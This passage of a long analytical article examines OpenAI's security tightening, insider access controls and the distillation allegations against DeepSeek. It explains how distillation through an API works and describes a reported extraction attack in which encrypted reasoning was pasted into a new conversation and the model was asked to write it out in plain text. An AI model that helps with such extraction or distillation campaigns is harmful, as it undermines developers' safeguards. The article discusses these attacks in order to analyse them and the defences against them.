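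Defenders of tight security can reply that looser security may be worse, because someone who steals the weights can use the model with no colleagues watching and can strip out its safeguards. In a newsletter about its 2024 report, RAND advised companies to give fewer people access to weights, run programmes against insider threats, and have outside experts test their security by acting as attackers. Davidson and colleagues also want strong security, including against senior executives, who could otherwise get access to a version of the model without safeguards.

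Both sides can have much of what they want if the company controls access to a model separately from knowledge about it. An employee can know that a new model is very good at finding software vulnerabilities, and which teams are using it, without being able to copy the weights or explain the training method. Davidson and colleagues ask companies to share such information, including what their models can do, what rules the models follow and how the company is using its computing power. A company could still share this if a tent covered only the training method, but not if it hid the whole project.

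Some conflict remains even with a narrow tent, because anyone looking for a secret loyalty has to examine how the model was trained, and the company is trying to protect those details.

A few reviewers might be enough, however. If five people joined the hypothetical tent of 50 to look for misuse, and each had a 30% chance of finding and reporting it, the chance that somebody would do so would rise from 39% to about 90%. The chance of a leak would rise by only half a percentage point if the reviewers were as discreet as everyone else. The 30% is a guess, and it would be far too high for reviewers who could not see the access records or who had to report to the project's leader.

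## DeepSeek, distillation and the reasons for the tightening

According to the Financial Times, the release of DeepSeek's R1 sped up OpenAI's security work. But OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which none of the four reported controls would stop. If DeepSeek was the reason for the controls, OpenAI must have been worried about something besides distillation.

### How distillation works

Engineers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher, and the model that learns from them the student. Distilling a model through its public service usually goes like this:

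1. The copier collects prompts in the subjects where the student should improve, such as mathematics or programming.
2. A program sends the prompts to the teacher through its API, the interface that lets other companies' software use a model, and stores the answers.
3. The copier throws out duplicates and answers that are clearly wrong.
4. The copier trains the student on the remaining pairs of prompts and answers.

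During training, the student gets a prompt and the beginning of the teacher's answer, and it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its error is −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token the teacher wrote, so the error is about 1.61 when p is 20% and about 0.22 when p is 80%. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average error over all the answers. The student gradually becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written, even in reply to prompts not in the collection.

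A company can distil its own model more efficiently than an outsider can, because it can also use the model's internal calculations and the probabilities of words the model did not output. *Adversarial Distillation*, published by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, explains that an outsider normally has only the finished text.

The text needed for distillation can be cheap. Suppose a copier wants 800,000 answers averaging 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total. They would cost $40,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, or $240,000 at the $60 per million that OpenAI charged for o1's output.

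These quantities are realistic for a reasoning model. *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE* reports that R1's training data included about 800,000 synthetic samples. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that R1's fine-tuning data came to 6.4 billion tokens. Neither figure shows which model generated the samples.

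Even $240,000 is small next to the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run. But the copier needs to start with a model like V3, and needs the chips and engineers to train it further.

The most useful text for training a student model is the teacher model's reasoning. The student learns very little from seeing only that the answer to a competition problem is 204, but several pages of working, including a wrong turn and its correction, show it how to approach similar problems. Companies therefore usually hide most of a model's reasoning from customers, and copiers try to trick the model into revealing it.

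A teacher model can also grade a student model's repeated attempts at a task, and training then favours the attempts with high grades. This is valuable when no simple rule can check the result, such as a large program translated into another programming language. Because the student learns from its own attempts, someone copying the teacher model doesn't need the teacher's reasoning.

### What OpenAI alleged

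In the autumn of 2024, before R1 came out, security researchers at Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, saw people they believed might be linked to DeepSeek taking a large amount of data through OpenAI's API. Microsoft told OpenAI. This account comes from unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025).

On 28 January 2025, eight days after R1's release, the White House's AI adviser David Sacks told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. He did not describe the evidence. The next day, OpenAI said more cautiously that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models", according to the statement in Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025). OpenAI also told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence of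 distillation but offered no proof, as DatacenterDynamics' *OpenAI claims DeepSeek used its model to train cheaper alternative* pointed out.

OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from using its outputs to develop competing models, so distillation by DeepSeek would have broken them. It is less clear whether distillation would have violated trade secret law because, as LawAI argues, a copier typically relies on answers that the service gives to anyone who asks. Suing DeepSeek would also have been awkward for OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025) noted that The New York Times and others were suing OpenAI for training on their work without permission or payment.

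OpenAI gave more detail in a memo to the US House committee on China on 12 February 2026. According to Bloomberg's summary, printed in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI found that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached American models through third-party routers, which hid where the requests came from. It also found that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically, and that networks of unauthorised resellers were selling its services.

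According to Bloomberg, the memo was mainly about how DeepSeek was training R1's successor, so it is better evidence of what DeepSeek's employees did later than of how they made R1.

Others have since overstated how firm the 2025 allegation was. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) wrote that both OpenAI and Microsoft had claimed in January 2025 that R1's training partly relied on ChatGPT. Microsoft had declined to comment to Bloomberg, and OpenAI had said publicly only that this "may have" happened. In written testimony to the House committee in April 2026, Mahmood called R1 the product of a distillation attack and cited a paper in which DeepSeek described using external data, though such data can come from many sources besides OpenAI.

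The US government made the strongest version of the claim in September 2026, when the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. The agencies allege that DeepSeek has distilled American models since at least late 2024 and used the results to train R1 and V3. Their passage on DeepSeek contains no account records or sample outputs, and its list of source models doesn't fit the dates, though the agencies may have information they cannot publish.

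The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek cannot have used either model for the original R1, released in January 2025, and both came out after "mid-2025", when the agencies say this distillation ended. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, since DeepSeek kept updating both, but the list is still weak evidence about the model that alarmed OpenAI.

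### What DeepSeek has said

DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Bloomberg in January 2025 or to Reuters after the February 2026 memo, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the American agencies that their accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a common and neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

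DeepSeek's most detailed account is a technical paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, which reports that R1-Zero learned to reason by trial and error, without worked examples. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To train R1 itself, DeepSeek started with thousands of examples of readable reasoning, followed by trial and error, a larger set of examples, and more trial and error.

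If this account is correct, a large part of R1's ability in mathematics did not come from copying anyone's reasoning. OpenAI's outputs could still have been in either set of examples, or in the training data for V3's base model, from which both R1-Zero and R1 started.

*Nature* published a version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), in September 2025. During peer review, DeepSeek's researchers responded to the allegation by saying that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that its base model had learned from the web, including any AI-written text already there.

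The denial is narrower than the allegation, and leaves open the possibility that DeepSeek's employees collected millions of OpenAI's answers and used them for something other than R1's reasoning. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning from customers, so ordinary API use would not have given DeepSeek the part it most needed.

People connected to DeepSeek probably did collect OpenAI's outputs on a large scale. Microsoft, OpenAI and the American agencies have all made similar claims, although the agencies may have relied on the companies for theirs. How much R1 gained from this is unknown. CNAS explains that measuring the gain would require training the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. Nobody outside DeepSeek has what is needed to do that.

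### Campaigns that companies reported in 2026

Anthropic's February 2026 report, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, is more specific about DeepSeek than OpenAI's memo. It attributes more than 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges it covers to DeepSeek. Anthropic based its attributions on network addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Some of the prompts had Anthropic's model, Claude, grade answers for use in training, and others asked for versions of politically sensitive questions that would get past censorship.

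DeepSeek's part in this was small. It had less than 1% of the 16 million exchanges, while Just Security attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, another Chinese company. The researcher Nathan Lambert estimated that the 16 million exchanges contained between 150 and 400 billion tokens. CNAS divides this among the three companies and concludes that each share would exceed R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude". An equal share would be about 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch estimates for that data. If DeepSeek's exchanges were of average length, it got between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than Epoch's estimate.

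That could still be valuable, since a few billion well-chosen tokens may be enough to improve one skill. But MiniMax accounts for most of the 16 million total, so that figure is weak evidence about DeepSeek.

Google reported a distillation campaign that sent more than 100,000 prompts to its Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. In April, the White House said foreign groups were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts for distillation, ASIS International reported.

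In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, OpenAI said that the operators were after its models' protected reasoning, the hidden record of how a model works through a task. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) gives the timeline. OpenAI first saw a low level of activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, 4,000 users sent 16,000 prompts that fitted the campaign's pattern. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the campaign, there were 15,000 suspicious users.

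The operators copied encrypted reasoning out of one conversation, pasted it into another and asked the model to write it out in plain text. This worked because the model could read the encrypted reasoning, so the operators didn't need to break OpenAI's encryption. OpenAI has since fixed the fault.

OpenAI said that people working for Moonshot AI, a Chinese competitor, were behind a "core cluster" of the activity. It gave no technical evidence for this and was not sure that all the activity was connected. It did not name DeepSeek as a participant. The case provides no new evidence about R1, but it shows that large-scale distillation of OpenAI's models was still a problem a year after the tightening.

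### What does hinder distillation

A company can start by checking customers' identities, payment details and locations, and banning anyone who breaks its terms. Resellers make this much harder. In China, businesses known as transfer stations sell access to American models through accounts they have bought or created. One of them, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses, according to CNAS. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours.

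Monitoring is meant to detect suspicious use rather than suspicious customers. An account that sends thousands of similar questions a day is easy to notice, but the OpenAI campaign averaged only four prompts per user over the two days in July. Such accounts would not stand out by volume, so OpenAI had to recognise what the prompts had in common.

A copier can also spread the work across several providers so that none of them sees all of it. Amazon, for example, sells access to other companies' models and promises not to share customers' prompts with the developers. American companies could share what they each see, but CNAS says uncertainty about competition and privacy law slows them down.

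The American agencies recommend quietly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers so that the answers are less useful for training. This could work well against a real copier. But if the company suspected an innocent customer, that customer would pay for worse answers and might never find out.

Hiding a model's reasoning removes the most valuable material for distillation. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, describes a combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports its main figures from OpenAI's internal tests, in which attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

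At 54.0%, a copier needs about 1.9 attempts on average to get one piece of reasoning, and at 0.2% it needs 500. If each attempt cost five cents, as a 5,000-token answer did in the earlier hypothetical, 800,000 pieces of reasoning would have cost about $74,000 at the old rate and $20 million at the new one. An attacker may still find a method that OpenAI did not test.

OpenAI now scans what its models send to outside software for leaked reasoning. If someone edits an earlier message in a conversation, the service also discards the reasoning that came after it, so that a user cannot change the context and then ask the model to explain its earlier reasoning. O'Shei objects that customers pay for this reasoning and need it to notice when an AI agent is going wrong, which is a real drawback for every customer.

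Even if OpenAI concealed everything else, the final answers would still be available for distillation, because customers pay for them. OpenAI can make distillation slower and more expensive, but cannot stop it entirely while selling access to its models.

### Could DeepSeek have been the reason?

The reported internal controls do none of this. CNAS likewise says that American companies invested heavily in cybersecurity and insider-threat programmes to protect their weights, and that distillation bypasses those defences. Tenting might help a little, though not enough to justify redesigning an office. If few employees know how OpenAI detects copiers, a copier is less likely to learn how to avoid detection.

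The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had added separate measures against distillation, but did not describe them. OpenAI may therefore have added those measures in response to distillation and tightened its internal security for another reason, and the article may have grouped the two together.

A better argument for the link doesn't depend on whether DeepSeek distilled anything. R1 showed that a competitor could match a new kind of model within months of its release. Once a model is on sale, its maker can do little to prevent this, but it can still protect the work it hasn't released.

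Suppose that OpenAI keeps a new method secret for six months before release, and that competitors then need a year to catch up. Its total lead is 18 months. If competitors learn to catch up in four months, the lead falls to ten. A leak at the very beginning would shorten the lead by six months in both cases, but that is a third of the longer lead and 60% of the shorter one, so OpenAI would be left with four months instead of a year.

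R1's release in January 2025 also showed OpenAI that at least one Chinese company had the base model, chips and engineers to use a stolen training method. That would be a good reason to put more research into tents and guard unreleased weights more closely, even if DeepSeek's account of R1 is entirely true.

R1 could also be read as evidence that secrecy achieves little. If DeepSeek worked out the method by itself, OpenAI's secrecy about Strawberry had kept it ahead for only a few months. But a lead of a few months can matter a lot in an industry where a model is out of date within a year, and OpenAI may well have decided to protect it.

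This argument can explain why the work sped up in 2025, but not why it began in 2024, before R1 existed. Microsoft's warning means OpenAI may have been concerned about DeepSeek by the autumn of 2024, but McKay dates the start of the work to the summer of that year.

### Spies, Meta and the press

Foreign espionage best explains why the tightening began. An outsider broke into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023. The attempt to phish its staff came in 2024, when American officials and investors were also warning technology companies about Chinese spying. Espionage also explains more of the measures than distillation does. A spy might try to enter a room, recruit an employee or copy a file over the network, and OpenAI reportedly tightened its defences against all three.

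China seems to have had similar worries. The Decoder's coverage of the July article mentions reports that DeepSeek's employees had to hand in their passports and that Chinese AI specialists were advised to avoid travelling to the United States. Such restrictions make sense only if the government or the company thinks these people's knowledge is worth protecting.

Some of the threat came from within the United States. In mid-2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, hired a number of OpenAI's researchers for its new AI laboratory. This could explain the tents, but not the fingerprint checks or the offline systems, which do little about what a departing researcher remembers. Meta is also unlikely to have been the main cause, because most of the hiring came only weeks before the article, and OpenAI had been using tents since 2024. The hiring could have made managers stricter about the tents, but researchers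 had moved between AI companies for years, so OpenAI already knew about the risk.

Leaks to the press are another plausible reason for the tents. Journalists were writing about Strawberry by name in the summer of 2024, before OpenAI had released anything from the project. The rule about checking a colleague's status before discussing a project seems well suited to preventing such leaks, which often begin with casual talk. This motive doesn't explain the egress rule, since reporters rarely seek model weights. If OpenAI did aim to stop leaks, the Financial Times article suggests it had limited success.

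These motives are compatible, and different managers may have had different ones. The head of a research team might want tents because colleagues keep leaving, while the security staff might want offline systems because of foreign intelligence services. Both could then have used DeepSeek to justify their requests for money.

The DeepSeek explanation was also a convenient one to give outsiders. A company that wants Washington to restrict its Chinese competitors has an interest in describing its security as a response to China, and concern about DeepSeek is less embarrassing to admit than the loss of researchers to Meta. The explanation may still be true, but the direct evidence for it is a remark by one unnamed person close to the security team. In its public reply, OpenAI attributed the spending to a wish to lead the industry in security and privacy.

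## What OpenAI had already published

OpenAI had been publicly describing its security for 21 months when the Financial Times article came out, and those descriptions include several of the reported controls. OpenAI wrote them to reassure customers and governments, so they are weak evidence of how well the controls worked. They are much better evidence of when the controls were introduced, because controls described in 2024 cannot have been a response to a model from 2025.

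### The egress rule and AccessManager

On 5 June 2024, seven months before R1 and thirteen months before the article, OpenAI published an outline of how it protected the supercomputers it uses to train its models. One sentence begins "We adopt a deny-by-default egress policy". Cryptopolitan's version of the July 2025 story quotes the same phrase. Either the newspaper's source used OpenAI's standard phrase or the newspaper took it from the post, and neither would be a reason to think the rule was new in 2025.

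The rule applied to OpenAI's research environment, where the company develops models it has not released. The environment ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI connected the storage that held weights to the rest of the environment by private links, which bypass the public internet, so a training program could load weights without internet access.

OpenAI also described AccessManager, a service it had built to handle access requests. A researcher who needs a set of weights searches AccessManager for the storage that holds them, and GPT-4 suggests a role (a bundle of permissions) that would let her in. The request goes to the approvers named in that storage's policy, and more than one must agree because the storage holds weights. Her access ends after a set period unless she renews it.

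GPT-4's suggestions were meant to steer people towards narrow roles. An engineer in a hurry tends to ask for a broad role that is sure to work, which may let her open many files she doesn't need. GPT-4 could suggest the wrong role, and OpenAI relied on the human approvers to notice.

More than one person also had to approve changes to the code that configures the infrastructure. This protects the other controls, because someone who could edit that code without a second person's approval might be able to add a destination to the allowlist or remove the egress rule. OpenAI staff and outsiders tested the defences by posing as attackers, and an external consultancy carried out a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break in. OpenAI did not name the consultancy or publish the results.

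The company kept considerable discretion over its security measures. It allowed exceptions to its rules as long as other protections made up for them. It introduced its summary of weight protections with "These measures may include", which does not commit it to any of them, although elsewhere in the post it says it already uses several. It also withheld its methods for detecting theft. That is reasonable, since a thief could use the details, but outsiders therefore cannot judge the part of the system that would matter most if the other controls failed.

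### Limits on who knows what

In December 2023, OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a policy for models that might become dangerous. The company promised that staff could read its reports on such risks, apart from redactions required by "internal compartmentalization of research work". Some research was therefore already closed to some employees more than a year before R1, and before OpenAI had a public egress policy.

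Under the same policy, if a model reached "high" risk, OpenAI might immediately give only "a limited nameset of people" access to its weights and algorithmic secrets, and require strict approval for anyone else. These restrictions would amount to a tent, but the reason for them would have been the danger of the model, such as its ability to help someone carry out a cyberattack, and not the commercial value of the method behind it.

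In a May 2024 safety update for a summit in Seoul, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it already restricted access to training environments and valuable algorithmic secrets "on a need-to-know basis". It said it wanted its security to eventually withstand sophisticated attacks by states, and it promised to share more in the coming weeks. The post on research infrastructure followed fifteen days later.

OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee that month and gave it 90 days to make recommendations. Paul Nakasone joined the board and the committee in June, according to OpenAI (2024). OpenAI published the results on 16 September in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The company was pursuing "expanded internal information segmentation" and hiring more people to watch for attacks around the clock.

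"Segmentation" is the closest OpenAI came in 2024 to describing tenting, and "expanded" implies that some segmentation already existed. The update came out in the same month as the preview of o1, which OpenAI had reportedly developed in a tent. That was four months before DeepSeek released R1, so R1 cannot explain the decision to segment information further.

Nakasone had run an intelligence agency, where compartmentalising information is normal, so it would be unsurprising if he favoured it. OpenAI did not disclose who had proposed what. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Safety and Security Measures with Independent Oversight* linked the committee's new powers to the boardroom fight of late 2023 over Sam Altman, the chief executive, and how fast to develop AI. On that account, the powers came at least partly from OpenAI's internal politics. Dane Stuckey became chief information security officer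 in October 2024, after the committee had reported, so he may have carried out the expansion but did not start it.

None of these documents uses the word "tenting" or includes the rule about checking a colleague's status before a conversation. The evidence for those details is still the Financial Times's unnamed sources.

### Offline systems and data centres

On 3 May 2024 OpenAI proposed six security measures for advanced AI:

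- chips that keep weights encrypted until the moment of use
- stronger isolation of networks, and of one cloud customer from another
- tighter operations and physical security at data centres
- audits designed for AI companies
- the use of AI in cyber defence
- redundant controls and continuing research into how they fail

The proposal's premise was that weights must be online to be used. OpenAI therefore disliked the word "airgap", which it called "an underspecified term" that hides the compromises involved. It preferred flexible isolation that would let AI systems work without an internet connection. It accepted that this would not suit internet-facing tools, but thought it might suit "the most sensitive workloads".

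This supports the versions of the July 2025 story in which OpenAI isolated only part of its technology. However, the May 2024 post was largely a plan, and OpenAI wrote that achieving the six measures at the scale of advanced AI would take research, investment and commitment. The newspaper's account therefore adds more on offline systems than on the egress rule. If the account is right, a measure OpenAI proposed in May 2024 existed, at least in part, by July 2025.

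The plans for data centres were also stricter than anything in the July report. They included extensive fortification, round-the-clock monitoring, rules requiring two people to be present, and a ban on carrying storage devices in or out. OpenAI wanted to investigate remote "kill switches" that would disconnect a data centre or wipe its data if an intruder got in.

OpenAI also wanted to prevent a cloud provider's engineers and technicians from reading its weights without authorisation. This was a practical concern because OpenAI had said in October 2023 that it shared the weights of its most powerful models with Microsoft and no other outside company (OpenAI, 2023). Some of the people who worked near the weights were therefore Microsoft employees, and fingerprint readers in San Francisco could not control their access.

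In 2025 OpenAI began planning many more very large data centres under a programme called Stargate. *Security on the Path to AGI*, which the company published on 26 March that year, describes work with partners on physical safeguards, monitoring and encryption for Stargate.

"OpenAI for Countries: Our Approach to Security", a 2025 paper on data centres and partnerships abroad, promised continuous oversight of everyone with access to OpenAI's systems, intellectual property and models. It said that nobody would get such access without OpenAI's direct approval. OpenAI was working with the American officials who control technology exports, so it had good reason to sound strict. The paper also concedes that some models may be too risky to run in some places, and keeping a model's weights out of a data centre prevents their theft from that site.

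### Fingerprints in a customer contract

The earliest public mention of biometric checks at OpenAI seems to be in an annex to its contract with business customers. The annex's version number is 111124, which probably means 11 November 2024. In it, OpenAI commits to requiring "biometrics or photo-ID badge and PIN" for its personnel to enter any of its facilities.

The annex makes it likely, but not certain, that OpenAI was using some biometric checks before R1. A company has little reason to put biometrics in a contract if it neither has them nor expects to. But because of the word "or", a building where everybody uses a badge and a PIN would satisfy the contract without a fingerprint reader.

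The check reported in July 2025 was also stricter, because employees can't lend someone a fingerprint as they can a badge and PIN. The newspaper described fingerprint scans for certain rooms and mentioned no alternative. If both descriptions are accurate, OpenAI went from allowing biometrics as one way into a building to requiring them for its most sensitive rooms.

The annex also covers the systems that serve customers, which the June 2024 post had left out. It commits OpenAI to blocking network traffic that is not on an approved list, restricting portable storage devices, and running background checks on relevant employees where the law permits. An ordinary background check might cover a criminal record and past employers, so the "enhanced vetting" in the July report presumably went further.

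A contract is somewhat better evidence than a blog post, because a customer could sue if OpenAI broke it. But the contract is meant to protect customers' data, so it is little evidence of how OpenAI secures the rooms where researchers discuss unreleased models.

### Publications after R1

Eighteen days after R1's release, before an AI summit in Paris, OpenAI published *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), its first general account of its security since the release. The update repeats OpenAI's 2023 language about protecting "proprietary and unreleased model weights" from hackers and insiders, and directs readers to the June 2024 post for the technical details. It does not mention DeepSeek. This is only weak evidence that R1 had changed nothing, because OpenAI had little time to change its security programme and then get approval to write about it.

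The March post contains clearer signs of extra effort. In June 2024, OpenAI had reported one outside penetration test of its research environment. By March, it had hired a specialist firm, SpecterOps, to run continuous simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. Its top reward for outsiders who report a security flaw also rose from $20,000 to $100,000.

These changes fit the newspaper's claim that security work sped up in 2025, but none of them is on its list of controls. The March post does not mention tents, biometrics, egress rules or DeepSeek. Its example of a threat is a phishing campaign against OpenAI's employees, which fits espionage better than distillation.

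OpenAI published two more documents on 15 April. One was its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), written for an international transparency scheme. In it, the company said that only people whose roles required it could access unreleased weights, and that it had a dedicated insider threat team with its own investigators and tools for spotting unusual behaviour. In 2023 it had mentioned only "insider threat safeguards". The team may be older than the report, but it already existed three months before the Financial Times article.

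The other was a new version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. It requires layered defences, divided networks and need-to-know access for any model with "High" capability, meaning one that could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm. The LessWrong critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the security appendix consists mostly of principles and themes, such as "Zero Trust". The objection is a good one, because a company could claim to follow the principle of least privilege whether 50 people or 500 could access the weights, if it thought they all needed to.

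On 17 July 2025, ten days after the article, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on the web. The company thought the model might be able to help novices make biological weapons and treated it as High, so the High standard applied.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) has a short section on the security of the model's weights. OpenAI wrote that it relied on access control, infrastructure hardening, egress controls and monitoring, and that it had teams for detecting attacks, studying threats and managing insider risk. It introduced the four controls with "As we have previously described", which suggests it did not consider them new. The section has no numbers and does not mention tents, fingerprint readers or offline systems.

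AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside critic's review, called this "one vacuous paragraph on security". The reviewer complained that OpenAI did not make clear whether it claimed to meet its own High standard, and that the standard was so vague that such a claim would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". The reviewer still thought OpenAI's overall work on the release was about as good as Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's.

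OpenAI reused the paragraph in the security section of *GPT-5*, its system card from August 2025, changing only the model's name and correcting a typo. Reuters' *OpenAI warns upcoming AI models may pose “high” cybersecurity risk* (2025) reports that OpenAI listed the same four kinds of control in December, when it warned that its coming models might be able to break into well-defended systems. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on a set of hacking challenges had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. The system card for OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, from March 2026, still had a section on security controls.

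### A reason that does not involve DeepSeek

OpenAI may also have sped up its security work in 2025 because one of its models was about to reach "high" risk. Under the 2023 framework, it had to harden its security by the time a model reached that level. It had also written that this hardening takes time and that it would need to forecast dangerous abilities in advance. If managers expected a model to reach the threshold by the summer of 2025, they had to tighten security in the months before, when the newspaper's sources saw it happen.

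This is an inference from dates, and OpenAI did not give it as a reason in its reported reply to the newspaper. The risk that a model might help with biological weapons is a good reason to protect its weights with egress rules and offline storage. It is a weaker reason to hide a training method from colleagues, though the 2023 framework did allow for that. DeepSeek, spies and the High threshold could all have contributed to the tighter security.

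### The dates of the reported measures

The table compares the earliest public trace of each reported measure, including the two appointments, with the release of R1 on 20 January 2025.

| Reported measure | Earliest public trace | Before R1? | Confirmed by OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information tenting | OpenAI, December 2023: some research already in compartments | Yes | In substance, as need-to-know access and "segmentation" |
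| Tenting of o1 | Financial Times, July 2025, about events before the preview of September 2024 | Yes, if the newspaper's sources are right | No |
| Fingerprint checks | OpenAI, apparently November 2024: biometrics as one of two ways to enter | Probably | Only as an option, and without mention of fingerprints |
| Offline systems | OpenAI, May 2024: a proposal | The proposal was, but the date of the systems is unknown | Only the proposal |
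| Deny-by-default egress | OpenAI, June 2024: in force for research | Yes | Yes |
| Stricter staff vetting | Financial Times, June 2024 | Yes | Only ordinary background checks |
| Tighter data-centre security | OpenAI, May 2024: a proposal | The proposal was | In general terms, in March 2025 |
| More security staff | OpenAI, September 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Measures against distillation | Financial Times, July 2025, without details | Unknown | It described such measures in 2026 |
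| Paul Nakasone joins the board | OpenAI, June 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Dane Stuckey becomes security chief | October 2024, according to press coverage | Yes | Not in these publications |

### Old policy or tighter enforcement?

For the egress rule, the press largely presented an old policy as new. OpenAI had published the rule, in the same words, more than a year earlier, and the trade press had noticed. In *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, McKay called the June 2024 post "a rare glimpse" of the company's defences. A year later, McKay covered the Financial Times story as a "lockdown". Most of the blame belongs to the outlets that retold the story, since the Financial Times itself had dated the start of the work to 2024.

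The other reading is that OpenAI extended an existing policy and enforced it harder. The published documents would hardly show this, because the same wording can describe very different levels of strictness. For example, the June 2024 post does not say how long a grant of access to model weights lasts. Suppose that ten new people get access each week and nobody renews. If a grant lasts 26 weeks, about 260 people have access at any time. If it lasts two weeks, about 20 do. OpenAI could therefore cut the number of people with access by more than 90% just by shortening the grants, without making any statement in the post false.

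The egress rule is just as flexible. An allowlist could hold 30 destinations or 3,000, and a manager could approve nearly every request for an exception or almost none. The person close to the security team who said that OpenAI had become "much more rigorous" may have meant that it was applying existing rules more strictly. An employee whose requests were suddenly refused would experience this as a new policy, even if the written rule was a year old.

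The evidence that the 2025 measures extended what OpenAI had already published is strongest for the offline systems, which OpenAI had proposed and was later reported to use, and for the fingerprint checks, which seem to have changed from optional to required. The evidence is also fairly strong for tenting. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that it was expanding the segmentation of information, and the newspaper's sources later described a change from all-or-nothing access to briefings on parts of a project. That is roughly what an outsider would expect if the company had done what it announced.

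OpenAI was probably extending a programme it had already made public, and many outlets mistook it for something new. One could test this with figures on how many people could open unreleased weights in December 2024 and in July 2025, how long the allowlist was on each date, and how many exceptions managers had approved. OpenAI did not include such figures in these publications.

A less flattering possibility is that the 2024 posts described the security OpenAI intended to have, and that some of the tightening in 2025 put those measures in place. The posts' hedged wording allows for this reading, and some of OpenAI's staff disputed its claims about security. The egress rule was also unfinished in 2025, since OpenAI changed its controls on outgoing traffic again in 2026.

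## Accounts from current and former staff

Some OpenAI employees complained about its security before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Most of those who later spoke to reporters did so anonymously. They are also not a fair sample of the staff, since an employee who thinks the security is good has little reason to contact a reporter. But they saw how the company's policies worked from day to day, which OpenAI's own publications hardly cover.

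### The intrusion of 2023

In early 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed the company's latest technology, and stole details about the design of its AI systems. The New York Times revealed this in July 2024, citing two people familiar with the incident. The Star reprinted the article as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*.

The hacker got algorithmic secrets but not model weights, because the breach did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The secrets were exposed because researchers need a forum to discuss their work, and anyone who breaks into it can read what they write there.

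Executives told staff about the theft at a company meeting in April 2023. They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not consider the theft a national security threat, since they thought the hacker had acted alone and knew of no link to another country's government. OpenAI did not inform the FBI or other law enforcement.

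The executives' first reason concerns who else was harmed and has little to do with the value of the stolen details. Their second reason depends on OpenAI having identified the hacker correctly, which the company did not ask law enforcement to check. Even if the hacker was a private individual, as OpenAI believed, that person could have sold the details.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

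Leopold Aschenbrenner was a technical program manager at OpenAI who worked on keeping future AI from doing serious harm. After the breach, he argued in a memo to the board that the company was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024.

Aschenbrenner said OpenAI had fired him for leaking other information outside the company, but that the real motive was political. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) cites a report by the news site The Information that he had allegedly leaked information to journalists. An OpenAI spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told The New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised, and that raising them "did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work, but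 did not specify which ones in the quoted reply.

Outsiders cannot determine why OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, but they can assess his claim that the company could not protect its key secrets if foreign agents infiltrated it. OpenAI came close to conceding this in May 2024, when it described resistance to sophisticated attacks by states as a future goal. His claim was probably true, though it probably applied to OpenAI's competitors too. RAND thought that no company could yet protect an online model against the most capable states.

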